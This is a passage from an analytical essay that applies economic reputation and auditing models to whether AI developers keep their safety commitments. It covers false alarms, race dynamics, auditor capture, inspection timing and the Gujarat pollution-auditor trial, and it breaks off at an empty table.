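Suppose an auditor finds 90% of breaches and reports 90% of those, but the developer keeps 90% of the reported findings out of the public version. Then p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081, and with δ = 0.9, R must be at least 2.37c. If the auditor found and reported every breach, p would rise only to 0.1 and the required R would fall to 2.11c. Publishing 20% of the original auditor's reported findings instead of 10% would double p and lower the required R further, to 1.69c. Better tests and longer access therefore help little if the contract lets the developer remove findings from the public version.

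An average p can also be misleading, because the developer chooses which promise to break. An auditor might catch nearly every late report but rarely notice weakened security. A developer that wanted to save money would then publish its reports on time and cut security. The relevant p is the one for the most tempting breach, which may well be the breach that is most expensive to prevent and hardest to detect.

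Delay also weakens deterrence. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputations work imperfectly because they reward quality only after a lag. In the audit game with p = 0.5, if a breach becomes public three rounds after it happens instead of one, the minimum R rises only from 1.22 to 1.27 for a patient developer (δ = 0.9), but from 3 to 9 for a less patient one (δ = 0.5). Even these three-round figures are too low, because a developer that has already broken its promise has less to lose by breaking it again before the report appears.

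### False alarms

An auditor can also accuse a developer of breaking a promise it kept, perhaps because the auditor misread a log or the promise was ambiguous. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed about the White House commitments often enough to make this a real possibility.

Let q be the chance that a developer that kept its promise nevertheless gets a damaging public report, and let p now be the chance of such a report after a breach. A careful developer keeps the public's trust from one round to the next with probability 1 − q, so the value of its future falls to V = (R − c)/[1 − δ(1 − q)]. Breaking the promise raises the chance of a bad report only from q to p, so the expected loss from a breach is δ(p − q)V. The condition becomes

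R − c ≥ c × [1 − δ(1 − q)]/[δ(p − q)]

False alarms weaken the incentive to be honest by making a good reputation worth less and by reducing the difference that honesty makes. The table shows the smallest R that keeps a developer honest when c = 1.

| δ | p | Minimum R without false alarms | Minimum R with false alarms in 5% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.11 | 4.22 |
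| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11.00 | 22.00 |

Keeping a promise can still pay when the auditor raises a few false alarms, provided it catches breaches reliably. If q, the chance of a bad report after good behaviour, is as high as p, the chance of one after a breach, no premium is large enough to make keeping the promise pay.

One remedy is to believe an accusation only if two independent auditors make it. This helps when false alarms are common. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, requiring a second auditor reduces the minimum R from 2.04 to 1.72. But with q = 0.05 it raises the minimum from 1.36 to 1.46, because both auditors detect the same breach only one time in four. Letting the developer respond before publication has a similar tradeoff, because the developer can either correct an error or argue away a true finding.

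Permanent distrust is also a harsh response to an audit report that may be wrong. If audits wrongly accuse honest developers in 5% of rounds, about 64% of honest developers will have lost the public's trust within 20 rounds.

### A race that ends the game

The condition assumes that the developer will still want people's trust in later rounds. That might not hold if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI system gained a lead so large that it no longer needed customers, investors or regulators to believe its promises.

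Klein and Leffler considered the equivalent problem for ordinary firms. If everyone knows which round is the last, the firm will cheat in it, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and won't pay for quality in that round, so the firm has no reason to stay honest in the round before, and so on back to the first. This unravelling requires a known end date, however, and if customers know only that the firm will close some day, a price premium can still keep it honest most of the time.

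Promises can still have value today because nobody knows when an AI race will end, or whether it will, but an uncertain end still weakens them. If the race has a 44% chance of finishing in each round, a developer with a δ of 0.9 behaves as if its δ were about 0.5. With p = 0.1, it then needs an R of 11 instead of 2.11. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, found the same effect in a model of employment. Workers who may lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to shirking need higher wages to keep them from shirking, because they have less to gain by working honestly.

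A prize for winning also raises the gain from cheating. If the prize is worth 1,000 and skipping a safety test raises the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, a breach gains the developer 51 instead of 1. Even with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, R then has to be about 12.3, ten times as much as before.

Rapid growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler noted that a firm expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium to keep its promise, because most of its profits still lie ahead. If the premium and the cost of the promise both grow by 20% a round, a developer with a δ of 0.75 behaves like one with a δ of 0.9 and no growth. But they observed that new, uninformed customers make cheating more profitable, and a fast-growing industry has many such customers.

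I find none of this reassuring about the last round itself.

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers tolerate occasional cheating because buying is still worthwhile on average. That reasoning works for hamburgers, one of their examples, but if an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the breach in the final round may be the only one that matters. The developer is also likely to realise that the final round is near before the public does, because it sees its own training results first.

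Embedded evaluators could reduce that advantage by watching the results as they arrive. A deposit held by a third party would also help, because a developer caught in a breach would lose it even if it no longer cared about its reputation. With c = 1 and p = 0.1, the deposit would have to be at least 10, and more if a breach could help the developer win the race. If winning would leave the developer with no use for money either, no later penalty can deter it, so someone must be able to stop the breach while it is happening.

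### Selling shares

A stock-market listing can create a last round for founders and early investors even though the company continues. Once they sell their shares, they no longer suffer if a breach becomes public later.

A planned listing can make insiders more careful before they sell their shares. Klein and Leffler showed that the market value of a firm's reputation equals the present value of the premiums buyers expect the firm to earn. With a premium of R = 1.5 per period, a cost of c = 1 for keeping the promise and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that value is 5 after deducting the cost. A scandal just before the listing could cost insiders all 5 at once. If a breach has a 50% chance of being exposed by then (p = 0.5), they gain 1 from it but face an expected loss of 2.5. If the audit report appears after they have sold, they lose nothing. An audit should therefore finish before the listing,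 and insiders should have to keep their shares until at least one later audit is public.

### Harms that come too rarely or too late

Customers can punish a restaurant after a bad meal, but a safeguard against biological weapons might be missing for years without any visible result. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody able to punish the developer, or no penalty close to proportionate to the harm.

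Audits partly solve this, because the penalty in the game comes when an auditor discovers a breach, even if the breach has caused no harm. If a developer promised to test a safeguard and didn't, an auditor can report that before any damage occurs. This makes audits more useful for rare dangers than a market in which buyers learn from accidents.

The size of the harm is a harder problem to solve, because the developer compares c only with the trust it might lose, not with the damage to everyone else. Keeping a promise might cost $1 billion and prevent an expected loss to society of $50 billion, yet a developer with only $500 million of future trust to lose will break it even if p is 1. Liability could make the developer pay for some of the harm to others, but no more than the company owns.

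It can also be unclear who caused an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model. It assumes that the model's provider suffers no direct loss of reputation and no liability when something goes wrong, on the grounds that the provider doesn't fully control how the other companies train and deploy the model. The provider can still have a reason to invest in safety, since its business customers may pay for a safer model, but this incentive is narrower than R. An audit of the provider's own promises avoids some of this confusion, because the provider can't blame its customers if it skipped a test it was supposed to run.

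### Will anyone carry out the punishment?

In the basic game, one exposed breach ends customers' trust forever. Real customers may forgive much sooner, especially if they have built their business on the developer's model and the alternatives are worse.

In the models of product quality, buyers punish a cheating firm because they expect another bad product. AI customers have much less of this motive. A company that uses an AI model to write software gets the same software whether or not the developer has guarded the model against thieves. A theft would mainly endanger other people, so switching developers would inconvenience the customer and bring little direct benefit. This seems to be the most serious problem with applying the theory to AI.

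The effect of forgiveness is easy to calculate. Let trust return after N rounds. The condition becomes

R − c ≥ c × (1 − δ)/[δp(1 − δᴺ)]

With c = 1, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the minimum R rises from 1.22 under permanent punishment to 1.65 if trust returns after four rounds, 2.17 after two and 3.22 after one. Shapiro and Stiglitz described the extreme case, in which a worker who can find an equally good job immediately after being fired has no reason not to shirk. An AI executive who could leave a disgraced company and raise money for a new one would have similarly little reason to keep a promise.

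Permanent punishment, even if credible, removes a developer's commercial reason to keep any safety promise, because a developer that can never regain trust has no premium left to protect. Unlike a fired worker, who leaves the workplace, the developer still has its models. For a developer that will stay in business, a long punishment that ends only after several clean audits is probably better.

The people most likely to penalize a developer for breaking a safety commitment are those who can bind themselves to do so beforehand. A government department or a bank could write into its contracts that it will stop buying from a developer after a confirmed breach. That takes the decision away from a manager who would find stopping inconvenient at the time, though a buyer with no good alternative might still waive the clause.

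### Blame that falls on the whole industry

The calculation so far penalizes only the developer that breaks its promise, but the public may conclude that AI companies in general can't be trusted. Klein and Leffler noted that when customers can't identify which firm made a bad product, the loss falls on the whole industry and quality declines. If five developers share the damage equally and p = 0.5, the one that broke its promise bears only a fifth of the expected penalty. This has the same effect as lowering p to 0.1, and it raises the minimum R from 1.22 to 2.11.

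If a single scandal destroys trust in all five developers, the guilty one still bears its full loss, but careful developers lose their premium too, just as they would after a false alarm. If each of four rivals has a 5% chance per round of causing such a scandal, a developer that does everything right has about a 19% chance of losing its premium in any round, and the minimum R is 1.73.

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, examined how long such damage can last. Employers in his model see only part of a person's record, so they also judge people by their group. A single period of widespread corruption can leave the group corrupt permanently. People who cheated then have already spoiled their records and have little reason to reform. Employers can't tell newcomers from older members and suspect them too, so honesty isn't worthwhile for newcomers either. In his example, a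 brief crackdown doesn't repair the damage, though he had no general proof that corruption spreads more easily than it recedes.

Sharing a reputation can sometimes motivate firms. Neeman and colleagues pointed out that a firm with an excellent record may relax, and one with a terrible record may give up. A shared name makes customers' opinions of each firm less extreme, which can keep both trying. Where poor quality readily exposes an incompetent firm, they found this benefit only if the group's reputation starts low and firms don't care too much about the future. Both conditions might hold in AI. But customers in their model see only the group's record, and it would be odd to hide AI developers' individual records from the public in the hope of recreating that effect.

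AI also has an advantage over Tirole's setting because it has only a few leading developers, all of them well known. According to Tirole, collective reputation would play no role if people could observe individual behaviour perfectly. Audits can make individual behaviour easier to observe by naming companies and testing them against comparable standards, so that a careful developer can distinguish itself after a rival's scandal. METR's single warning about rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI may be useful to the public, but it gives none of the four companies a record of its own to protect.

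## How a record of clean audits changes belief and behaviour

The calculations so far assume that every developer weighs the cost of keeping a promise against the trust it could lose by breaking it, but the public can't be sure that this describes any particular developer. A careful developer would keep its promise even if cheating were profitable, while an opportunist keeps it only as long as doing so is profitable. In many economic models, a developer's reputation is the probability, in the public's view, that it is careful, and each audit report changes that probability.

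### Why an opportunist behaves well

The models grew out of a puzzle about chain stores. Suppose a chain has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. It would like to deter later rivals by fighting the early ones. But in the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it has no reason to fight. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Honesty fails for the same reason in an audit game with a known last round.

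Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assumed that rivals are slightly unsure what the chain wants, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently did much the same. If rivals think the chain might, with some small probability, like price wars, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would show that it doesn't like them.

The same doubt can keep an opportunistic developer honest in such a game. Say the public believes with probability 0.6 that a developer is careful, and will pay the trust premium in the last round if that belief is at least 0.5. Let the premium be 3, the cost of keeping the promise 1, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. An opportunist will cheat in the last round. If it also cheats in the round before, it saves 1 but has an even chance of losing the final premium, which is worth 2.7 to it then. The expected loss of 1.35 is larger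 than the saving, so it keeps its promise in that round.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a similar doubt matters in games without a last round. If others think there is any chance that a player is committed to a course of action, and the player is patient enough, it can expect to earn nearly as much as if it were known to be committed. In the basic audit game, universal distrust was always a possible outcome, however good the incentives. A patient developer can overcome this distrust if others initially think it might be committed.

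An opportunistic developer that perfectly imitates a careful one behaves well, but its audit record will be identical to the careful developer's, which makes its character hard to judge. The record therefore predicts a developer's behaviour well while its incentives stay the same, but poorly once they change.

### What ten clean audits are worth

In the easiest case, suppose that a careless developer breaks its promise in every round, a careful one never does, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. The public initially considers the two types equally likely. If each audit catches a breach with probability p, a careless developer passes n audits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean audits, the public's probability that the developer is careful is therefore 1/[1 + (1 − p)ⁿ].

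After ten clean audits, the belief is 0.74 if each audit has a 0.1 probability of catching a careless developer, and 0.999 if that probability is 0.5. Reaching 0.95 takes 28 of the weaker audits or five of the stronger ones. Twenty-eight audits would take seven to fourteen years at the pace of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is one every three to six months.

Strong audits also bring people with different initial beliefs closer to agreement. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5 reaches 0.996 after ten of the stronger audits, but only 0.42 after ten of the weaker ones.

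These figures are too favourable to the auditor, because a real opportunist wouldn't cheat in every round. If it cheats in one round out of five, and the auditor can't predict which, an audit that catches half of all breaches has only a 0.1 chance of catching it in any given round.

The formula also assumes that each audit is an independent chance to catch a careless developer, but audits may share a blind spot. Every auditor might rely on the same logs, use tests that the models recognise, or work under contracts that leave out the same part of the company. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a blind spot hides a careless developer from every audit, and that the audits otherwise work as before. A careless developer then passes n audits with probability 0.3 + 0.7(1 − p)ⁿ, which never falls below 0.3, so belief can never exceed 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

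| Clean audits | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1, possible blind spot | p = 0.5, possible blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.89 | above 0.999 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The first five of the stronger audits account for nearly all of the change in belief, so the money for the next fifteen would be better spent on looking for the blind spot. A different sort of audit helps much more than another round of the same sort. If a second auditor has a 0.3 chance of a blind spot, independent of the first auditor's, both permanently miss a careless developer only 9% of the time, and the ceiling rises to 0.92. A third such auditor would raise it to 0.97. But hiring three firms doesn't achieve this if they all see the same evidence. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors is checking whether the company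 follows its own safety commitments, so no number of clean reports from them should change anyone's mind about whether it does.

Field evidence fits the claim that early observations matter most. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein and McManus (2013) studied the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site. The badge helped sellers most when they had short track records and when few competitors had the badge. A new AI developer should likewise gain more from a good audit than an established one would, though on-time delivery, which the badge rewards, is much simpler to verify than a safety commitment.

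### Why good reputations fade

A long clean record also protects a developer's reputation from its next bad report. Let p be 0.5 again, but suppose that 5% of audits of careful developers end in a false alarm. After two clean audits, the public's belief that the developer is careful is 0.78, and one bad report cuts it to 0.27. After ten, it is 0.998, and the same report cuts it only to 0.984, because the public is now much more likely to believe that the auditor made a mistake. An opportunist with ten clean audits can therefore cheat once with almost no damage to its reputation.

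Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this temptation eventually destroys an opportunist's reputation for being careful. In their basic model, one long-lived player faces a succession of others who each act once. The others see only a noisy public signal of what the long-lived player did. Any signal can follow any conduct, but good and bad conduct produce different frequencies of signals in the long run. Under these assumptions, a player can't permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that would be against its interest in a single round, such as keeping an expensive safety promise.

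In the simplest case, a developer's conduct depends only on its current reputation. An opportunist must then cheat at least some of the time. Suppose the public were certain that even an opportunist would keep its promise in the coming round. A careful developer and an opportunist would be equally likely to get a bad report, so the public would learn nothing from one and would ignore it. The opportunist, foreseeing this, would cheat after all. Because an opportunist sometimes cheats, its reports are slightly worse on average than a careful developer's, and over enough rounds the public can identify it by the difference.

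The public also eventually recognises a developer that is truly careful. An opportunist that loses its reputation for being careful can still keep some trust, because people can rely on its incentives. Cripps and colleagues give an example that fits the audit game quite well. In each round, a developer earns 2 if it is careful and trusted, 3 if it cheats and is trusted, 1 if it cheats and is not trusted, and nothing if it is careful and not trusted. Suppose the audit report is clean nine times in ten when the developer is careful and five times in ten when it cheats. While people still think the developer might be truly committed, it can expect to average nearly 2 or more per round if it is very patient. Once they know it isn't committed, its average can be anything from 1, with no trust at all, to 1.75.

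The theorem also gives no time scale for the fading. If it takes fifty audits, the result hardly matters for an industry that may be unrecognizable in five years. Cripps and colleagues justify studying the long run partly by arguing that an observer often can't tell how old a relationship is. But we can tell how long AI developers have been audited, and nearly all of their records are short.

Two things can stop the fading. One is an auditor that never accuses an innocent developer. A single bad report then proves a breach, however long the developer's clean record, and the theorem no longer applies. This is a reason to spend money on avoiding false alarms, even if doing so lowers p somewhat.

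The other is continuing doubt about what the developer is like now. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model should let a player's character change over time, as several earlier models do. AI companies change chief executives, owners and safety staff, and any of these changes can make a careful developer careless. Suppose there is a 5% chance between audits that a careful developer becomes careless, and the same chance that a careless one becomes careful. With p = 0.5 and no false alarms, belief that the developer is careful then levels off at about 0.95 just after a clean audit and falls to 0.91 before the next. The developer never becomes so trusted that people stop paying attention, so it always has a reason to show that it is careful. The same assumption means that audits become less informative as they age, and that a clean record from before a change of leadership should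 count for less.

Judging by prices in ordinary product markets, reputations can recover as well as fade. In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic modelled a recall as a sign that the firm had made too little effort. In the model, the firm's price and value fall at the recall and then climb steadily until the next defect. Using data on recalls and share prices, he estimated that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value, so firms had fairly little to lose even though customers could see these defects.

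### When looking good gets in the way

In the work discussed so far, the desire for a good reputation is at worst too weak, but in the model in Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) it does harm. A long-lived player is so eager to look good in the current period that others no longer benefit at all from dealing with it. In his lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) describes the general problem as pandering, where a reputation rewards the wrong kind of effort.

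This could happen with incident reports in AI. Suppose a careful developer searches hard for problems and finds something worth disclosing in 20% of rounds, while a careless developer has so many accidents that it must disclose one in 60%. A disclosure would then lower the public's estimate of the probability that a developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.25. The careful developer can avoid this by searching less thoroughly or by calling a borderline incident minor. Its record then improves, but the public learns less and the developer fixes fewer faults. GovAI reported a similar worry about the thresholds in Anthropic's old policy.

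The usual remedy is for the auditor to judge how the developer searched for faults as well as what the search found, so that the developer gets credit for finding its own faults. Ely and Välimäki also found that such losses are avoidable if everyone involved has long-run objectives. A government agency that will deal with the same developer for years has reason to tolerate an embarrassing disclosure now to encourage honest ones later, while a customer choosing a chatbot for immediate use does not.

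### Effort between one certificate and the next

A safeguard that worked in March may not work in June, even if the same people still run the company. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) allows for such changes by defining reputation as the market's belief about a firm's current quality rather than its character. In the model, quality depends on past investment and persists for a while, so a firm benefits from today's effort over time, and neglect takes time to show.

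In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, which firms make an effort depends on the kind of news that reaches the market. If people learn mainly from good news, such as a breakthrough, firms with poor reputations have the most reason to invest, and those with excellent reputations make little effort. If people learn mainly from bad news, the firms with the best reputations work hardest because they have the most to lose, while a firm with a poor reputation may give up. An auditor that publishes only breaches is a source of bad news, so it will do more to keep a respected developer careful than to reform one that nobody trusts. A distrusted developer also needs some way to earn good news.

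*Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) models a firm that chooses when to buy a certificate that its quality is high. The firm knows its own quality, but the public sees only the certificates, which are always accurate. The firm's income rises in proportion to its reputation. When customers expect a new certificate and none appears, they conclude that quality has dropped.

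If a firm's decisions depend only on its current reputation, it makes no effort while its reputation is good and at most some effort once its reputation is at its lowest. It can also fall into what Marinovic and colleagues call an over-certification trap. Customers expect frequent certificates, so the firm has to keep buying them, and the fees use up the profit that made quality worth having. A good firm in the trap earns no more than it would if certificates didn't exist. Cheaper certificates don't help, because customers then expect them more often. The complete lack of effort depends on the special assumption that quality never slips while the firm makes a full effort, but Marinovic and colleagues argue that the trap would also arise in more general models.

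They recommend an industry standard that fixes the interval between certificates. If the interval is too short, the fees use up the reward, and if it is too long, the firm neglects quality just after passing. When certificates are cheap enough, an established firm that fails to renew should lose its place in the programme, while a newcomer that fails should get another chance. In American medicine, a shorter interval met strong opposition. In 1990, the board that certifies specialists introduced renewal every ten years. When it decided in 2014 to require renewal every two to five years, more than 20,000 doctors signed a petition for the old rule.

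AI developers are far from having too many audits, but like the firms in this model, they often decide when outsiders can inspect them.

### Surprise checks and scheduled reviews

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, let a regulator choose when to inspect a firm. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance. Each inspection costs it money and reveals the firm's current quality accurately and publicly. There are no fines, so the firm cares only about its reputation. Quality changes at random moments, at a rate of λ per year, and the firm's effort influences whether it gets better or worse.

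Effort today benefits the firm only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. If that inspection is T years away, the yearly interest rate is r, and the effect of effort wears off at a yearly rate λ, the incentive for effort is multiplied by the factor e^(−(r + λ)T). Suppose effort costs a fraction k of the income that a fully trusted firm earns. The firm then makes a full effort only if the expected value of that factor never falls below h = k(r + λ)/λ.

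With scheduled inspections, the firm's motive is weakest just after a visit and grows until the next one. The regulator must make the interval short enough that the motive is sufficient even at its weakest, so it is stronger than necessary the rest of the time. The longest interval that works is ln(1/h)/(r + λ). With random inspections at a constant rate, the firm always faces the same risk of a visit, even on the day after one. The rate needed is (r + λ)h/(1 − h).

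Random inspections can be much less frequent than scheduled ones. Suppose that r is 0.1, that quality changes twice a year on average, and that effort costs a fifth of the income from full trust. Scheduled inspections must then happen about every nine months (1.35 times a year), but random ones only 0.56 times a year on average.

Varas and colleagues found that purely random inspections are best if the regulator cares only about firms' incentives. Scheduled reviews are best if firms need little persuading and the regulator mainly wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one would find little new. When both matter, the best policy can be to wait for a fixed period after each inspection, have some chance of inspecting when that period ends, and inspect at random from then on. Random inspections are favoured when effort is costly for the firm, and also when quality changes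 very quickly, since a firm could otherwise improve it just for a scheduled visit.

The evidence from practice is more limited than the theory. Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which American companies that had random workplace safety inspections saw injury rates fall by 9.4% compared with companies that had none. This is good evidence that inspections work, but it doesn't show that surprise inspections work better than scheduled ones, because the comparison companies weren't inspected.

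Other models agree only in part. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models an employer inspecting somebody who works on a long project. Random inspections are best if the work mainly delays breakdowns, as most safety work does, and periodic inspections are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) also favours monitoring in which bad news arrives at random and immediately ends the relationship. The monitoring becomes more precise and less frequent over time. But *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that scheduled inspections can achieve the highest possible compliance if the firm reports its own breaches. The inspection cycle is suspended while the firm admits to being out of compliance. Varas and colleagues likewise expect fines to shift the balance toward scheduled reviews. So a developer that had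 put down a deposit and reliably disclosed its own failures would need fewer surprise inspections.

### Models that change between releases

A model's release is about the worst time to audit it if the aim is to give the developer good incentives, because the developer sets the release date and knows months ahead when the auditors will come. Meanwhile, the developer trains new models, uses them internally, and changes the safeguards around them.

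Suppose those safeguards change about once a month instead of twice a year, and the other numbers stay the same. Scheduled audits would have to come about every seven weeks to keep the developer careful throughout. If only releases trigger audits and releases are six months apart, the developer has too little reason to look after its safeguards for the first 19 of the 26 weeks between audits. Random audits would need to come about three times a year. The exact figures depend on invented inputs and on the assumption that an audit reveals everything, which AI audits don't. But it is clear enough that auditing only at releases can leave long periods when the developer has too little reason to be careful. The Hugging Face attack, which no release audit could have caught, is consistent with this.

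A surprise audit is hard to arrange when the developer has to set up the auditor's accounts. An embedded evaluator with lasting access avoids this problem, because staff know the evaluator is on site but don't know which system the evaluator will open next. A six-week visit is more like a scheduled inspection.

An auditor could also use stored records, drawing a past week by lottery and asking for everything the company's monitoring recorded in it. The developer can't go back and behave better in that week, so the effect is much like that of an unannounced visit, provided that nobody can alter the records afterwards. Anthropic's planned central record of critical AI development work could serve this purpose. Varas and colleagues mention that an inspector has to be able to commit to being random. An inspector of thousands of restaurants can promise to visit a fixed share each month, but with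 half a dozen developers it would be hard to tell chance from favouritism. Holding the lottery in public would deal with this problem.

When random audits happen at a rate of three a year, there is about a one-in-five chance that none falls in a given six months. That is long enough for a developer to give notice of a weaker promise and adopt it without another audit under the old wording. A scheduled review before each release would give customers and governments fresh information when they decide whether to rely on a new model. A model used only inside the company has no release date, so its reviews need a different trigger. American aviation rules require some aircraft checks after every 400 to 600 hours of flight, and an AI developer could similarly promise a review after a set number of hours of work by its internal agents.

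## Why auditors go easy on those who pay them, and what field evidence shows

Auditors have clients to keep, so the probability that they catch a breach depends partly on what an honest report would cost them in lost business. The calculations so far have mostly treated this probability as fixed.

### Capture, error and fraud

A developer can get a clean report it doesn't deserve through error, capture or fraud. An auditor makes an error when it misreads a log or chooses a weak test. Honest errors should hurt developers about as often as they help them. A captured auditor goes easy on a developer it depends on, but it may sincerely believe its report because it didn't notice that it was giving the developer the benefit of every doubt. An auditor commits fraud when it writes something it knows to be false.

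Training and better tests reduce errors, and the threat of punishment deters fraud, but neither does much about a bias the auditor doesn't notice. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued that auditors who are closely involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try.

A single report rarely shows which of these is the cause. Over many reports, capture produces mistakes that mostly favour the client and get larger as more business is at stake.

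### The auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor has found a breach. If it reports the breach, it loses the client and a share k of its future profit. If it covers the breach up, it keeps the client, but with probability d somebody exposes the cover-up and the auditor loses all its business. A cover-up therefore loses the auditor a share d of its future profit on average, so reporting is at least as profitable only if d is at least k.

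A 2% chance of exposure is enough to keep an auditor with 50 equal clients honest. The chance must be 33% with three clients and 50% with two. If one client provides 80% of the auditor's profit, the chance must be 80%.

Two of these assumptions are extreme. The client might not leave after a bad report, and an exposed auditor might keep some of its business. Let s be the chance that the client leaves and L the share of its profit that the auditor loses if exposed. Honesty then pays if d × L is at least s × k. Suppose an auditor has three equal clients, each with a 50% chance of leaving after a bad report. If exposure costs the auditor all its profit, d has to be at least 17%. If exposure costs it a quarter of its profit, d has to be at least 67%. L might well be small where clients rather than the public choose the auditor, since some clients like an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

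An auditor can also soften its judgment, which is less risky than covering up a breach. It can call the breach a "weakness", mention it only late in the report, or accept the developer's promise to fix it by the next audit. Nobody may ever be able to prove that the auditor went easy on the developer, so d is close to zero and leniency is more profitable than honesty even if k is small. Capture is therefore more likely to affect a report's tone and emphasis than its facts.

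### Certifiers that reveal little

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri used a model to show that an auditor that never lies can still tell the public very little. The model has a monopoly certifier that announces in advance what it will publish and keeps its word.

Suppose the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If the certifier reveals only that a seller came to it, and every seller comes, buyers expect a certified product to have a quality of 0.5. They assume that a seller who stays away has a worthless product, and offer nothing. The certifier can then charge every seller close to 0.5. If it instead published each product's exact quality, sellers of poor products would stay away. The most it could earn would be an average of 0.125 per seller, by charging 0.25 to the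 better half, which is about a quarter of what it earns by keeping quality hidden.

A badge reading "independently assessed" could work the same way for AI developers. Each developer would buy it to avoid suspicion, and the public would learn nothing about their safeguards. The White House Accord makes this more likely because it calls for an outside auditor but not a public report.

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2005) drops Lizzeri's assumption that the certifier can't take bribes. The certifier then stays honest only if its future fees are worth more than a bribe, so the fees have to be high, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge if bribery were impossible. These high fees play the same role as the price premium in Klein and Leffler's model, except that they go to the auditor. An auditor that enters the market by charging low fees has little to lose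 by selling a false audit.

Strausz also found that honest certification tends toward monopoly, because a certifier with more clients risks more by taking a bribe from one of them. If each client brings a profit of 1 per round and δ is 0.9, future profits are worth 18 to a certifier with two clients and 180 to one with 20. AI has only about half a dozen leading developers, so even an auditor that worked for all of them would have few clients. Relying on a single auditor would also bring back the problem of blind spots, so no number of auditors is best for preventing both bribery and blind spots.

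*Rating the Raters* (Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, 2009) finds that concern for its reputation can keep a credit rating agency honest if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those ratings are its main business, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. An auditor may likewise be strict only until it has built up enough trust to exploit, so its long clean record is open to the same doubt as a developer's.

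Clients can also shop for a good result. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a bond issuer who sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it. The issuer publishes only the favorable ratings, and some investors trust them without question. Two competing agencies can then serve investors worse than one would, because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating. Inflated ratings are more likely in booms, when more investors are trusting.

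Shopping for auditors distorts the record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a bad safeguard. A developer that takes a bad safeguard to two auditors and publishes only the better result gets a pass 36% of the time, and with four auditors it gets one 59% of the time. Bolton and his co-authors suggested that issuers should pay before they learn the rating, and that every rating should become public.

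These models reach different results about competition. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, whereas in the ratings game it makes matters worse. The important difference is whether the client can withhold a result it dislikes.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that auditors respond to incentives comes from a two-year randomized trial involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

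A 1996 court order required plants with high pollution potential to have an audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

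The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
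- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the engineers found levels above it at 59%. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Careless measurement can't explain this pattern, because it would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit. The auditors were making up readings that were within the limit but not low enough to look suspicious.

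The next table covers all the pollutants together.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
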